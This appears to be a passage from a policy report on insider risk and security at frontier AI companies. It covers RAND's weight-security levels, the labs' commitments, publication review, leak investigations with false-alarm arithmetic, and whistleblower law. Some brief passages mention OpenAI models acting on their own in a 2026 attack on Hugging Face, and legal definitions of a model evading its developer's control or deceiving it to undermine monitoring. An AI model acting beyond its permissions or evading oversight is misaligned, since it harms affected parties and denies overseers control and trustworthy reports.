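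The episode also shows that a strict rule can have large exceptions. The Financial Times had reported a year earlier that OpenAI's systems blocked outside connections by default. Some research runs could evidently still reach the internet in July 2026, presumably because researchers needed them to, and each approval may have been reasonable at the time.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced stronger encryption and tighter network access for Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Its *Safety overview* (2026), published at the model's release in September, adds that the company encrypted checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A checkpoint from late in training can be almost as valuable to a thief as the finished model, and a long training run produces many.

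### RAND's five security levels

Calling security "strong" means little without saying which attackers it should stop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the type of attacker and the approximate scale of attack that each should withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate scale |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
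| SL2 | Professional hackers taking an opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

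A company at one of the first four levels can probably stop the attacker named for that level. The requirement for SL5 is weaker, because the company need only plausibly be able to stop most such operations. RAND considered SL5 impossible to reach at the time and thought a company would probably need help from national security agencies to get there. RAND also lists example measures for each level, but as information for security teams, not as a standard that a company can pass or fail.

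SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, so a company that aims for SL2 may work hard to keep hackers out without promising any protection against its own staff. Insiders also vary more than a single row can show. An employee with a grudge and no access to the weights is much less dangerous than a senior engineer whom a foreign intelligence service is paying or threatening.

RAND designed its security levels to protect model weights, so a company could in principle reach SL4 and still lose a training method to a competitor that hires someone who knows it.

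### What the companies now promise

Google goes furthest in tying its current policy to these levels. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This level adds measures against insiders and well-funded criminals to RAND's SL2. Google's examples include dedicated insider risk teams, background checks for people with sensitive access, and test attacks that imitate well-resourced opponents. Earlier versions recommended plain SL2, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy. The author welcomes the change but finds that Google still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability,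 and doesn't say who inside the company can block a release.

Google recommends SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, with measures to stop anyone from gaining access alone, and SL4 for models that could replace a whole team of its researchers at similar cost. It acknowledges that states might well want to steal cyber models, but argues against higher security for them because defenders will have AI too and stricter measures would slow innovation. That trade-off is reasonable to consider, though it depends on defenders adapting quickly enough.

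These are recommendations, and Google may go ahead with a model under less security if it judges that security adequate, for instance because it matches what competitors apply to similar models. Google also says it follows the aims of RAND's levels rather than the specific measures, so outsiders cannot use RAND's list to check whether Google meets a level.

Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the current version, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections, the standard it introduced with Claude Opus 4. It recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could stand in for top weapons specialists or automate AI research. For models that could automate AI research, it also recommends controls that would stop even a malicious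 chief executive from using them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations on its own, with one exception. If it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained the risk.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic previously made a stronger commitment, which was to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now argues that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones may take the lead. Google similarly says that its recommended levels will do little good unless the whole field adopts them.

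This argument is weaker for theft than for pausing. If one company has a clearly better model, a thief can't get an equally good one from a rival, so the leader's security matters whatever the others do. The argument is stronger when several companies have similar models, because a thief can then choose the easiest target. Each company also pays for its own security, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else.

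On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its ASL-3 security standard must protect against. The earlier standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revised one excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has access to systems that process model weights or can ask for temporary access, so a person can qualify without being especially skilled. Greenblatt objected that the definition might cover a large share of the staff, depending on what counts as "systems that process model weights", which Anthropic had not explained.

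Anthropic's plan for two-person approval is aimed at those employees, although the company did not promise in 2025 that the ASL-3 protections would stop them. Its current policy also includes a goal called "eyes on everything", under which it would keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. The company has also begun two research projects on unconventional security, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. It shares the full roadmap with all full-time employees and publishes it with redactions, partly to avoid helping attackers.

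OpenAI names no RAND level in the security sections of either of its frameworks. It says its practices protect against "external and internal adversaries" and lists general standards such as ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Its Frontier Governance Framework adds that the company screens and trains employees and contractors, watches for unusual activity, and by default restricts what running models can send out. OpenAI does not say how capable an insider these measures should stop, and "internal adversaries" covers both insiders who copy files carelessly and those who work for a foreign state.

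The wording may be general because the Frontier Governance Framework has legal weight. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from internal and external parties. The law lets each company decide how much protection against insiders to promise, but a company that promised SL3 could face a penalty for falling short.

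OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is partly out of date. When the company published the current version in April 2025, it had no models with Critical capability, its highest category, and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra's hacking ability. Eleven days later, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI tightened security in the meantime, so the delay mostly affected outsiders, who had no published standard for judging the new measures.

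Of the three companies, Google states the clearest target, Anthropic is the most explicit about which insiders it left out, and OpenAI has described its recent changes in the most detail. Outsiders can't tell from any of this how well the controls would work against a determined employee. Companies hire people to test their systems by attacking them, but they rarely publish the results because attackers would read them.

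### Review before publication

Employees also release information by publishing research. Frontier AI companies review papers before publication, and publishing an approved paper is not a leak. Managers and lawyers can consider whether a paper reveals a trade secret, helps criminals or makes the company look bad, and its authors may not be able to tell which concern decided the outcome. In a classified programme, a government would also carry out its own review.

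Google DeepMind published freely for years, and its scientists built their careers on their papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former researchers, reported that the company had made publishing harder. It had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. One researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to research and was changing its policies in a way that would let its teams keep publishing.

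A six-month embargo lasts longer than OpenAI's lead with o1 did, so it could cover most of the period in which a new technique is worth keeping secret. Delaying a safety finding that long could mean other companies release models with a flaw that somebody already knows how to fix.

The researchers also told the newspaper that Google DeepMind had become reluctant to release work that made its Gemini models look bad. They said it stopped one paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it feared appearing hostile. A person close to the company disputed this, saying the company does not block papers on security flaws but tells the affected developer first and gives it time to respond. Such advance notice is normal, and without the paper's history it is hard to say which account is right. If the researchers are right, Google DeepMind put its relations with OpenAI ahead of the interests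 of ChatGPT's users.

Google had faced a similar dispute in 2020, when it asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. The paper mainly discussed published work, so the dispute had little to do with trade secrets. Gebru objected and left the company, and she and Google disagree about whether she resigned. Reuters then reported that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics" and had in some cases asked authors to strike a positive tone.

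At OpenAI, the best-documented complaints concern policy and economics. Miles Brundage, who later co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, left his post as senior adviser for AGI readiness in October 2024. He wrote that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important because the company had become so prominent and reviewed its publications from so many angles. He accepted that companies need some limits and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but the constraints had become too much for him.

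Wired reported in December 2025, citing four people, that OpenAI had become more hesitant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI that September, had warned colleagues in a parting message that the economic research team was torn between serious analysis and advocacy for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that as a leading developer of AI it also had to build solutions. OpenAI said that its economic research was rigorous and that it had expanded the team's scope. A company can reasonably choose to spend money on solutions rather than on forecasts of harm, but the public then hears less about possible harms from the people with the best data.

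Strict publication review can also work against secrecy. Scientists who cannot publish have little to show future employers, and one former Google DeepMind researcher called being unable to publish a career killer. If these scientists leave for a competitor or a university, they take what they know with them, which limits on data leaving the network cannot prevent. A company that wants to protect its algorithmic secrets therefore has some reason to let researchers publish the work that reveals the least.

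Anthropic has written rules for redacting its public Risk Reports, though they do not apply to ordinary research papers that employees want to publish. The company must disclose that each redaction exists and try to explain it briefly. Permitted reasons include trade secrets, legal duties, privacy and public safety. The *Risk Report* of February 2026 was the first under these rules. If a report covers models that can automate AI research and its redactions would prevent readers from judging the conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must see nearly the whole text and publish an opinion, including on whether the redactions were reasonable. The reviewer may not reveal confidential details such as a model's design, size or cost, but is otherwise free to criticise the company. For less capable models, outside review is optional unless the trust that helps to oversee Anthropic asks for it.

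## Monitoring staff and investigating leaks

Access limits and publication review reduce the number of secrets an insider can pass on, but people can still leak the secrets they need for their work. Frontier AI companies therefore also monitor what staff do on company systems and investigate leaks. With both methods, it is much easier to identify suspects than to prove that they leaked anything.

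### How an inquiry runs

An inquiry usually begins with an alert or a news story. After an alert, the investigator has to find out whether anything left the company. When the inquiry begins with a news story, the investigator knows what became public but not who disclosed it, and so compares the article with internal documents, looking for matching figures, names or phrases. If a number appears in only one draft of a plan, the story probably came from that draft or from someone who had read it.

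Access records show which accounts opened the leaked document and when. The resulting list of suspects is imperfect because it includes people who opened the file by mistake and omits people who learned its contents without opening it. The investigator also has to consider board members, investors and business partners, who receive confidential material too.

If investigators suspect one employee, an interview can explain activity that looks incriminating in the logs, such as opening files that a manager had asked for. The company then closes the case, issues a warning, removes the employee's access, dismisses them or, if it suspects theft, sues or goes to the police. Its lawyers also have to check whether labour or whistleblower law protects the disclosure, because if it does, the company may be unable to punish the employee even if they did leak the information.

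Legal limits on monitoring and investigating employees vary by US state, according to Gelman, Hastings and colleagues (2026) in *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management*. Employers may generally monitor their own equipment, but Illinois and New York forbid them to demand access to employees' personal accounts. New York also requires advance notice of electronic monitoring, and a Maine law enacted in 2026 makes employers disclose it in job interviews. California protects personal social media accounts but makes an exception for investigations of misconduct.

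### OpenAI's search tool

In February 2026, Palazzolo reported in The Information's *To catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT* that the company's security staff investigated leaks using a version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents, email and Slack, a workplace messaging service. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the staff give it the text of a news article, and it looks for files or channels that contain the same information. It then shows who had access to them, which suggests where the story may have come from.

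This account relies on one unnamed source. It is unclear whether the tool has helped OpenAI catch anyone, how often it points to the wrong document, or whose approval the security staff need before they search colleagues' email. It is also not publicly known what makes this version special. The Decoder notes that OpenAI engineers had recently described an internal agent that answers employees' questions about company data and can draw on Slack messages and documents. If the security team adapted that agent, the main difference may be that its version has permission to read everyone's messages.

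A fast search could lead a company to pursue minor leaks as well as serious ones. If each inquiry takes days, investigators have to limit themselves to serious cases, but if it takes minutes, they can produce a list of names after every unflattering article. The list shows who could have known the information, which is much easier to establish than who leaked it.

### Why most alerts point to innocent people

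Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom are leaking. Its monitoring software flags 90% of leakers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

Leakers flagged: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

Innocent employees flagged: 4,995 × 0.01 ≈ 50

Share of flagged employees who are leakers: 4.5 ÷ 54.5 ≈ 8%

The software flags about 54 people, and about 50 of them have done nothing wrong. Innocent employees outnumber leakers by 999 to one, so even a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are leakers. If the company cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%, the software would still flag about five innocent people along with the 4.5 leakers, so slightly fewer than half of its flags would be correct.

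A false alarm rate of 1% may be optimistic. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested language models on 385 artificial log entries, including four that showed an insider at work. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found all four but also flagged 39 of the 381 ordinary entries, or about 10%. In a test of 385 entries with no insider among them, it flagged 45. An investigator who saw only those alerts could easily have concluded that an insider was at work. The model dates from early 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

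False alarms also accumulate. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) includes a test on CERT, a widely used artificial dataset of office activity. Software that learned each account's normal behaviour caught 89% of the insiders but raised 291 false alarms a day. At half an hour each, checking them would take about 18 people working full time. Combining the software with other detectors cut false alarms to between 1.5 and 5 a day but caught only half of the insiders.

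Better design can avoid some of this trade-off. In another experiment from the same research, a check compared how much data each account read with its usual amount for that hour of the day. It found 29 of 39 data thefts that showed up in only one log, and it added no false alarms. A version that ignored the time of day raised false alarms about nightly backups.

Suspicious behaviour is hard to identify because unusual behaviour often has a good reason. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) explains that telling harmless behaviour from suspicious behaviour requires knowledge of the person's role, their current task, the data involved and the wider organisation. AI researchers are probably hard to assess, because they change projects often, read widely and sometimes work at night when a training run fails. The paper suggests that AI agents could take in this context and make it practical to monitor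 whole organisations routinely.

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten language models on this kind of reasoning, using a simulation of 51 days at a company with three problem employees: a careless one who left a password or key in shared code, a disgruntled one and a thief. Some models reached perfect final verdicts, a much better result than the earlier tests suggest, though there were only three people to find. But models with equally accurate verdicts differed by a factor of about 100 in how many false alarms they raised at the first stage. A company that acted on the first stage alone would therefore treat its staff very differently depending on which model it used.

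The simulation's disgruntled employee wrote passive-aggressive Slack messages, read other departments' work tickets and was active at odd hours. A safety researcher who complained about another team's model and read up on it late at night would closely match that description. The simulated thief wrote no passive-aggressive messages. Software that weighs an employee's mood could therefore flag a critic and miss a thief.

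### When leaked documents share readers

After a second leak, an investigator can compare two lists of readers. Suppose 200 of the 5,000 employees had seen one leaked document and 150 had seen the other. If access were random, the number of people on both lists by chance would be:

200 × 150 ÷ 5,000 = 6

If one person leaked both documents, that person is on both lists. The investigator has narrowed 5,000 names to about seven, but six of those people are innocent. Without other evidence, each has a one-in-seven chance of being the source.

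In practice, colleagues on the same team read many of the same documents. If both documents came from one project, 120 of the 150 people who saw the second might also have seen the first, which would leave 119 innocent suspects instead of six. A third leak might not narrow the list much. If 100 people had seen the third document and they were all on the same team, up to 100 suspects would remain. With random access, it would probably clear all six innocent suspects, since on average only 0.12 of them (6 × 100 ÷ 5,000) would have seen it.

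Comparing lists of who had access to leaked documents works best when the documents come from unrelated projects, because few people see both. Even then, those few tend to be executives, their assistants, and staff in legal, security or communications, whose jobs give them wide access, so their names will keep appearing whether or not they leak anything.

The calculation also assumes that one person leaked both documents. Reporters often have several sources, and if two people leaked one document each, neither may be on both lists. In that case, the investigator would still have about six names and could not tell from the list that all of them were innocent.

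### How much proof a dismissal needs

US civil courts normally require a claim to be more likely true than not, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. A company that employs people at will usually doesn't have to meet either standard before dismissing someone, so it can largely choose its own. Unless a specific law protected the employees, the company could dismiss someone over an 8% chance of guilt, or dismiss all seven people in the second example to be sure of removing the source.

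Investigators should require stronger evidence when a mistake would have worse consequences. An alert justifies checking a log, but it is a poor reason to read months of someone's messages, and it can't justify a dismissal on its own. A dismissal should require evidence about the particular person, such as a record of the document going from their account to a reporter. Even then, someone else may have been using the account. In one of Flynt's scenarios, an attacker telephoned an employee and then logged in as them. The better models cleared the employee, while the weaker ones detected the attack but misjudged the employee's part in it.

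A second test can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose the company in the first example gave the 54 people another test with the same error rates but different causes of error. On average, it would flag about four leakers and 0.5 innocent people, so about 89% of those who failed both tests would be leakers.

Real tests are seldom so independent. An employee who works at night to talk to colleagues in Asia will set off every detector that treats late hours as suspicious. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) describes a system that gives each user a trust score and adjusts its sensitivity according to past alerts, whether or not they were correct. A false alert may therefore make the system more likely to flag the same employee again, and an investigator would be wrong to count the two alerts as separate evidence. The system also compares people with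 others in similar roles, which should prevent some false alarms.

Requiring stricter proof also lets some leakers escape. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models a company that plants decoy files, or honeypots, to catch insiders. With one decoy, a rule that requires two visits before raising an alarm eliminates false alarms if innocent employees never return to the decoy. But the rule is useful only if malicious insiders do return. Flynt found a similar drawback in requiring two different signs of trouble, since his careless employee left only one.

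It may not matter much if a company fails to identify a careless employee, because it can remove an exposed password without punishing anyone. But failing to catch someone who is copying model weights could be disastrous, so a company could reasonably suspend a suspect's access on fairly weak evidence. It can restore access a few days later if the suspicion proves wrong, whereas a dismissal is much harder to undo.

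### Dismissals at Meta and other companies

Meta has made the largest publicly confirmed set of dismissals for leaking at a big AI developer. At a staff meeting in January 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that everything he said leaked, and a recording of the complaint reached the press. Guy Rosen, the chief information security officer, then warned employees in a memo that leakers could be fired and that some recently had been. The memo was soon leaked to The Verge, a technology news site (Pringle, 2025, *Meta said it would fire staff who leaked company intel*).

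On 27 February, Meta confirmed that, after an investigation, it had dismissed "roughly 20" people for sharing confidential information outside the company. *Meta fires employees for leaks amid Zuckerberg's Trump pivot* (The Star, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who said that company policy forbids leaks "no matter the intent" and that Meta expected more dismissals. *Meta Says It Has Fired 20 Employees For Leaking Information* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, had told staff that the company was "making progress on catching people".

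The twenty people dismissed were fewer than one in 3,000 of Meta's employees. The company did not say how it had identified them, what each had shared or how many suspects it had cleared, so outsiders can't judge the evidence. The recent leaks had mostly concerned Zuckerberg's meetings and the company's politics, and there is no sign that anyone was dismissed for leaking AI methods. The leaks also affected other employees. Quartz reported that Meta had stopped letting employees vote on which questions to put to Zuckerberg and had removed the live chat for commenting on presentations.

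OpenAI later dismissed an employee after an internal investigation found that they had used confidential information to bet on prediction markets, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, which cites Wired. The company also dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 and said that it had done so after an investigation, KSL's *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* reports.

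In May 2026 US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with fraud and money laundering. They allege that he made $1.2 million on the prediction market Polymarket by betting on which people would top Google's list of the year's searches, after looking up the answers in an internal tool. Betting on secret information isn't quite the same as leaking it, though other traders can learn something if a large bet moves the odds.

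The case shows why access records are sometimes nearly useless on their own. In a U.S. Department of Justice statement, an FBI official accused Spagnuolo of abusing his "elevated access", but Google said the tool was open to all employees, according to *A Google engineer is facing federal charges* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If Google is right, being able to open the tool did not set him apart from any other employee. The bets were more telling evidence, including $937,688 wagered that one celebrity would not come first. Google placed him on leave and said it would take appropriate action.

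Google explained its reasons more fully in November 2019, when it dismissed four employees. In a memo that Fortune (2019) published in part, the company accused them of systematically searching for colleagues' material outside their jobs, and of continuing after a reminder about the rules. It said it had not dismissed anyone for looking at documents in the ordinary course of work. The reminder makes an innocent explanation less likely, but the dismissed workers said Google was punishing them for labour organising. If so, Google used the access records to build its case but had another reason for investigating them.

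Neither xAI nor Anthropic has publicly confirmed dismissing anyone for leaking. In February 2025, xAI employee Benjamin De Kraker wrote that the company had told him to delete a post ranking its unreleased Grok 3 model against competitors, or lose his job. He resigned. A June 2026 lawsuit, covered in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), concerns an engineer who says xAI dismissed him over safety complaints, a separate issue from leaking. Companies have little reason to announce that they dismissed someone for leaking, so there may well have been cases that were never made public.

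### Whether monitoring deters leaks

Monitoring may prevent leaks by making people afraid of being caught, but nobody can count the leaks that did not happen. Some of the best evidence for deterrence comes from *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015), a study of 392 restaurants that had installed software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell, mainly because the same workers changed their behaviour rather than because dishonest ones left.

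An engineer thinking of selling a secret may respond to the risk of discovery in much the same way, but someone who believes a disclosure will prevent serious harm may accept the risk. At Meta, an employee leaked a memo that threatened dismissal. The leak suggests that threats have limits, but it doesn't show how many others read the memo and kept quiet.

Research on resentment of monitoring mostly concerns software that measures productivity. In a 2022 meta-analysis of electronic monitoring at work, Siegel, König and Lazar found slightly lower job satisfaction, slightly more stress and no improvement in performance. In *Stripped of Agency* (2023), Thiel and colleagues found that people who knew they were under surveillance were more likely to cheat on a task. Surveillance apparently made them feel less responsible for their conduct, and the effect was weaker when people felt their employer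 treated them fairly. Staff may accept monitoring for leaks more readily if they agree that foreign spies are a real danger.

Gelman and colleagues report, from a review of 120 sources, that employees often see monitoring as a sign of distrust, though a clear purpose can soften that view. They also list resentment among the traits of people who deliberately harm their employers, so monitoring that seems unfair could add to the risk it is meant to reduce. They do not say how much monitoring deters such harm. They recommend that employers explain what they monitor and why, train staff, and tune their software to produce fewer, more relevant alerts.

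The review also finds that most insider incidents are unintentional. Fear of punishment does little to prevent those. Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, for example, and an automatic check before release would have been more useful than an investigation afterwards.

Monitoring also creates new secrets that can leak. In Germany, managers at the clothing chain H&M kept notes on employees' health and family problems, which came to light when someone accidentally exposed them on a company network drive. A regulator fined H&M €35.3 million. A tool that searches every employee's email would be even more attractive to a spy than notes like these. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room, had allegedly already misused one of the company's internal AI tools.

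## Confidentiality agreements and the disclosures that law protects

A company may usually punish an employee who leaks its information in breach of a confidentiality agreement. The exceptions are protected disclosures, which the law bars companies from punishing even when an agreement prohibits them. US law has no general rule protecting disclosures. It protects only disclosures about particular subjects to particular recipients, and most of it long predates frontier models.

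### What an AI employee signs

New employees normally sign a confidentiality agreement before they start. It typically covers all non-public information they learn at work, including failed safety tests as well as training methods, and still applies after they leave. If someone breaks it, the company can dismiss them, sue for damages and ask a court to forbid further disclosures. Breaking a contract isn't a crime in itself, so a researcher who tells a friend about a failed test takes a much smaller legal risk than one who copies source code.

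An invention assignment gives the company ownership of what employees create in their jobs. A researcher who devises a better way to monitor models therefore can't take it to another laboratory without permission. California exempts inventions that employees make in their own time, without the employer's equipment or secrets, unless the invention relates to the employer's business or research. Almost any useful software arguably relates to the business of a company trying to build general-purpose AI.

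Non-disparagement clauses forbid criticism, including opinions and publicly known facts. They appear mostly in the agreements that people sign when they leave a company. A former employee who said she agreed with a newspaper article criticizing her old company's safety record would reveal no secret, but she might break the clause. Companies usually offer severance in exchange for this promise, but OpenAI relied on compensation that its employees had already earned.

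### OpenAI's exit agreements

Much of an OpenAI employee's pay came as equity, which vested (became the employee's own) over several years. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. People who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, risked losing all their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher whose stake was worth nearly $2 million, refused to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

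OpenAI could also hurt former employees without cancelling their equity. Its shares did not trade publicly, so staff could normally sell them only in a tender offer, which the company arranged. Anyone OpenAI excluded would keep equity they could not sell. Five senators asked Altman to give up the power to exclude former employees in a letter of 22 July (U.S. Senate, 2024).

Soon after Vox's first article, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature on them. The signature does not prove that he knew, because chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely. But OpenAI's record of never taking back equity is a weak defence, because the threat alone could keep former employees from speaking.

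Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from their promises not to disparage the company, except where OpenAI had promised not to disparage them. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told senators on 31 July that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees and updated its documents. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan described his answer in a letter of 8 August (U.S. Senate, 2024) and asked for copies of the new documents.

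By then a group of OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Their letter of 1 July 2024 alleged "systemic violations" of federal law, on four grounds that Warren and Trahan quote:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
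- The agreements were themselves confidential, even where their terms broke securities law.
- Employees had to give up the reward that Congress created for people who report such violations.

The last point involves large sums, since the SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in a successful case worth more than $1 million. The whistleblowers argued that the SEC should act even though OpenAI was already changing its contracts, because otherwise AI companies would keep signalling to staff that they must stay quiet. These are allegations, and the SEC seldom comments on complaints. OpenAI's decision to change its contracts shows that it could not defend the terms in public, but does not prove that they were illegal.

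Other companies had used similar terms. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its past severance agreements contained non-disparagement clauses, and it released the people who had signed them from those clauses.

### Three rules that override a contract

A hypothetical researcher in San Francisco tests how well her company can monitor its models. The company adopts a design that, like recurrent depth in OpenAI's Astra, leaves less of a model's reasoning readable. She concludes that with this design the company could not catch a model that is planning something harmful. No law forbids the design, and the company has broken none of its published promises. Her manager has listened to her and disagrees, so she wants to know whom else she can tell.

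The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for exit agreements that made staff waive whistleblower rewards. The rule would help the researcher only if she thought her company had misled investors, because a dangerous design that the company describes honestly is not a securities violation. She would have a possible violation to report if the company had told investors that it could monitor all its models.

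Such claims to investors will become more common as OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to go public. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may also protect employees of listed companies who report securities or shareholder fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

Trade-secret law contains a second exception. Since 2016, it has protected people from lawsuits and prosecution for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity doesn't by itself stop an employer from firing them. It would also do little for the researcher, who does not suspect a violation, though she could ask her own lawyer whether there has been one.

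Labour law covers working conditions, which do not include dangers to the public. The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees, unionised or not, the right to act together over pay and working conditions, and this can include talking to journalists. It excludes supervisors and independent contractors. If the researcher and two colleagues complained publicly that they had four days to test each model, the act would probably protect the complaint, but not a description of the model's design. California separately forbids employers to stop staff from disclosing their working conditions, with a similar exception for trade secrets.

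In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the National Labor Relations Act, ruled in *McLaren Macomb* that an employer breaks the law merely by offering a severance agreement with very broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The board's interpretations tend to change with the party in the White House, so it is risky for employees to rely heavily on this ruling.

### Laws that cover warnings about AI

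None of these rules protects someone who thinks a lawful decision is dangerous, but some newer laws do, as do a few older ones not written with AI in mind.

| Law | Who may report | What they may report | To whom | Belief needed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53's safety rules | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Reasonable cause | In force since January 2026 |
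| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | Violations of law, including SB 53 | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Reasonable cause | In force |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Managers, public bodies | Reasonable belief | In force |
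| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Workers, former workers, contractors, suppliers' staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, authorities, sometimes the public | Reasonable grounds to think the information true | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors, current and former | Violations of federal law; poor responses to serious danger; security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Reasonable belief | Bill, still pending in August 2026 |

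New York's AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, is missing from the table because it contains no whistleblower section.

### California's SB 53

California already protected any employee who reported a violation of law. The state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) helps whistleblowers most by creating new violations to report, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to report a serious incident. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the law and AI research institute LawAI, describes this as the law's major success.

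The researcher needs SB 53's narrower protection, which covers reports of danger when nobody has broken a rule. She must first be a "covered employee", which the law, as reproduced on the legal reference site FindLaw, defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". She probably qualifies because her job is to test monitoring. LawAI notes that courts could read the phrase broadly enough to include anyone with a role in information security, or narrowly enough to cover only a few members of the safety team. A chip engineer who noticed the same flaw would probably have no protection. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

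The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition does not include losing the ability to monitor a model, so the researcher would have to argue that a model nobody can monitor could evade control, and that the result could be a disaster on that scale. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would support the first claim, because OpenAI's models had acted on their own, but the second is more speculative.

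SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident would not help her. It includes a model deceiving its developer to undermine monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. In her case the developer itself weakened the monitoring by choosing the design, so there has been no incident and the company has not broken the law by failing to report one.

The whistleblower section, also on FindLaw, requires an employee to have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a specific and substantial danger, even if she turns out to be wrong. If she has that, she may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with power to investigate, and the company may not enforce a contract that would prevent her. Her claim seems reasonable but far from certain, and LawAI worries that this uncertainty will keep people quiet. It also notes that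 "federal authority" is undefined and may not include members of Congress.

SB 53's protections are stronger once a case reaches court. If the researcher shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues and must consider the risk that other employees will stay silent about things they may lawfully say. The official penalty for retaliating against someone who raised a concern or made a protected disclosure is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking other parts of SB 53. A $10,000 penalty is negligible to a large developer, which by definition has more than $500 million in revenue, but a lawsuit might not be.

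### New York's RAISE Act

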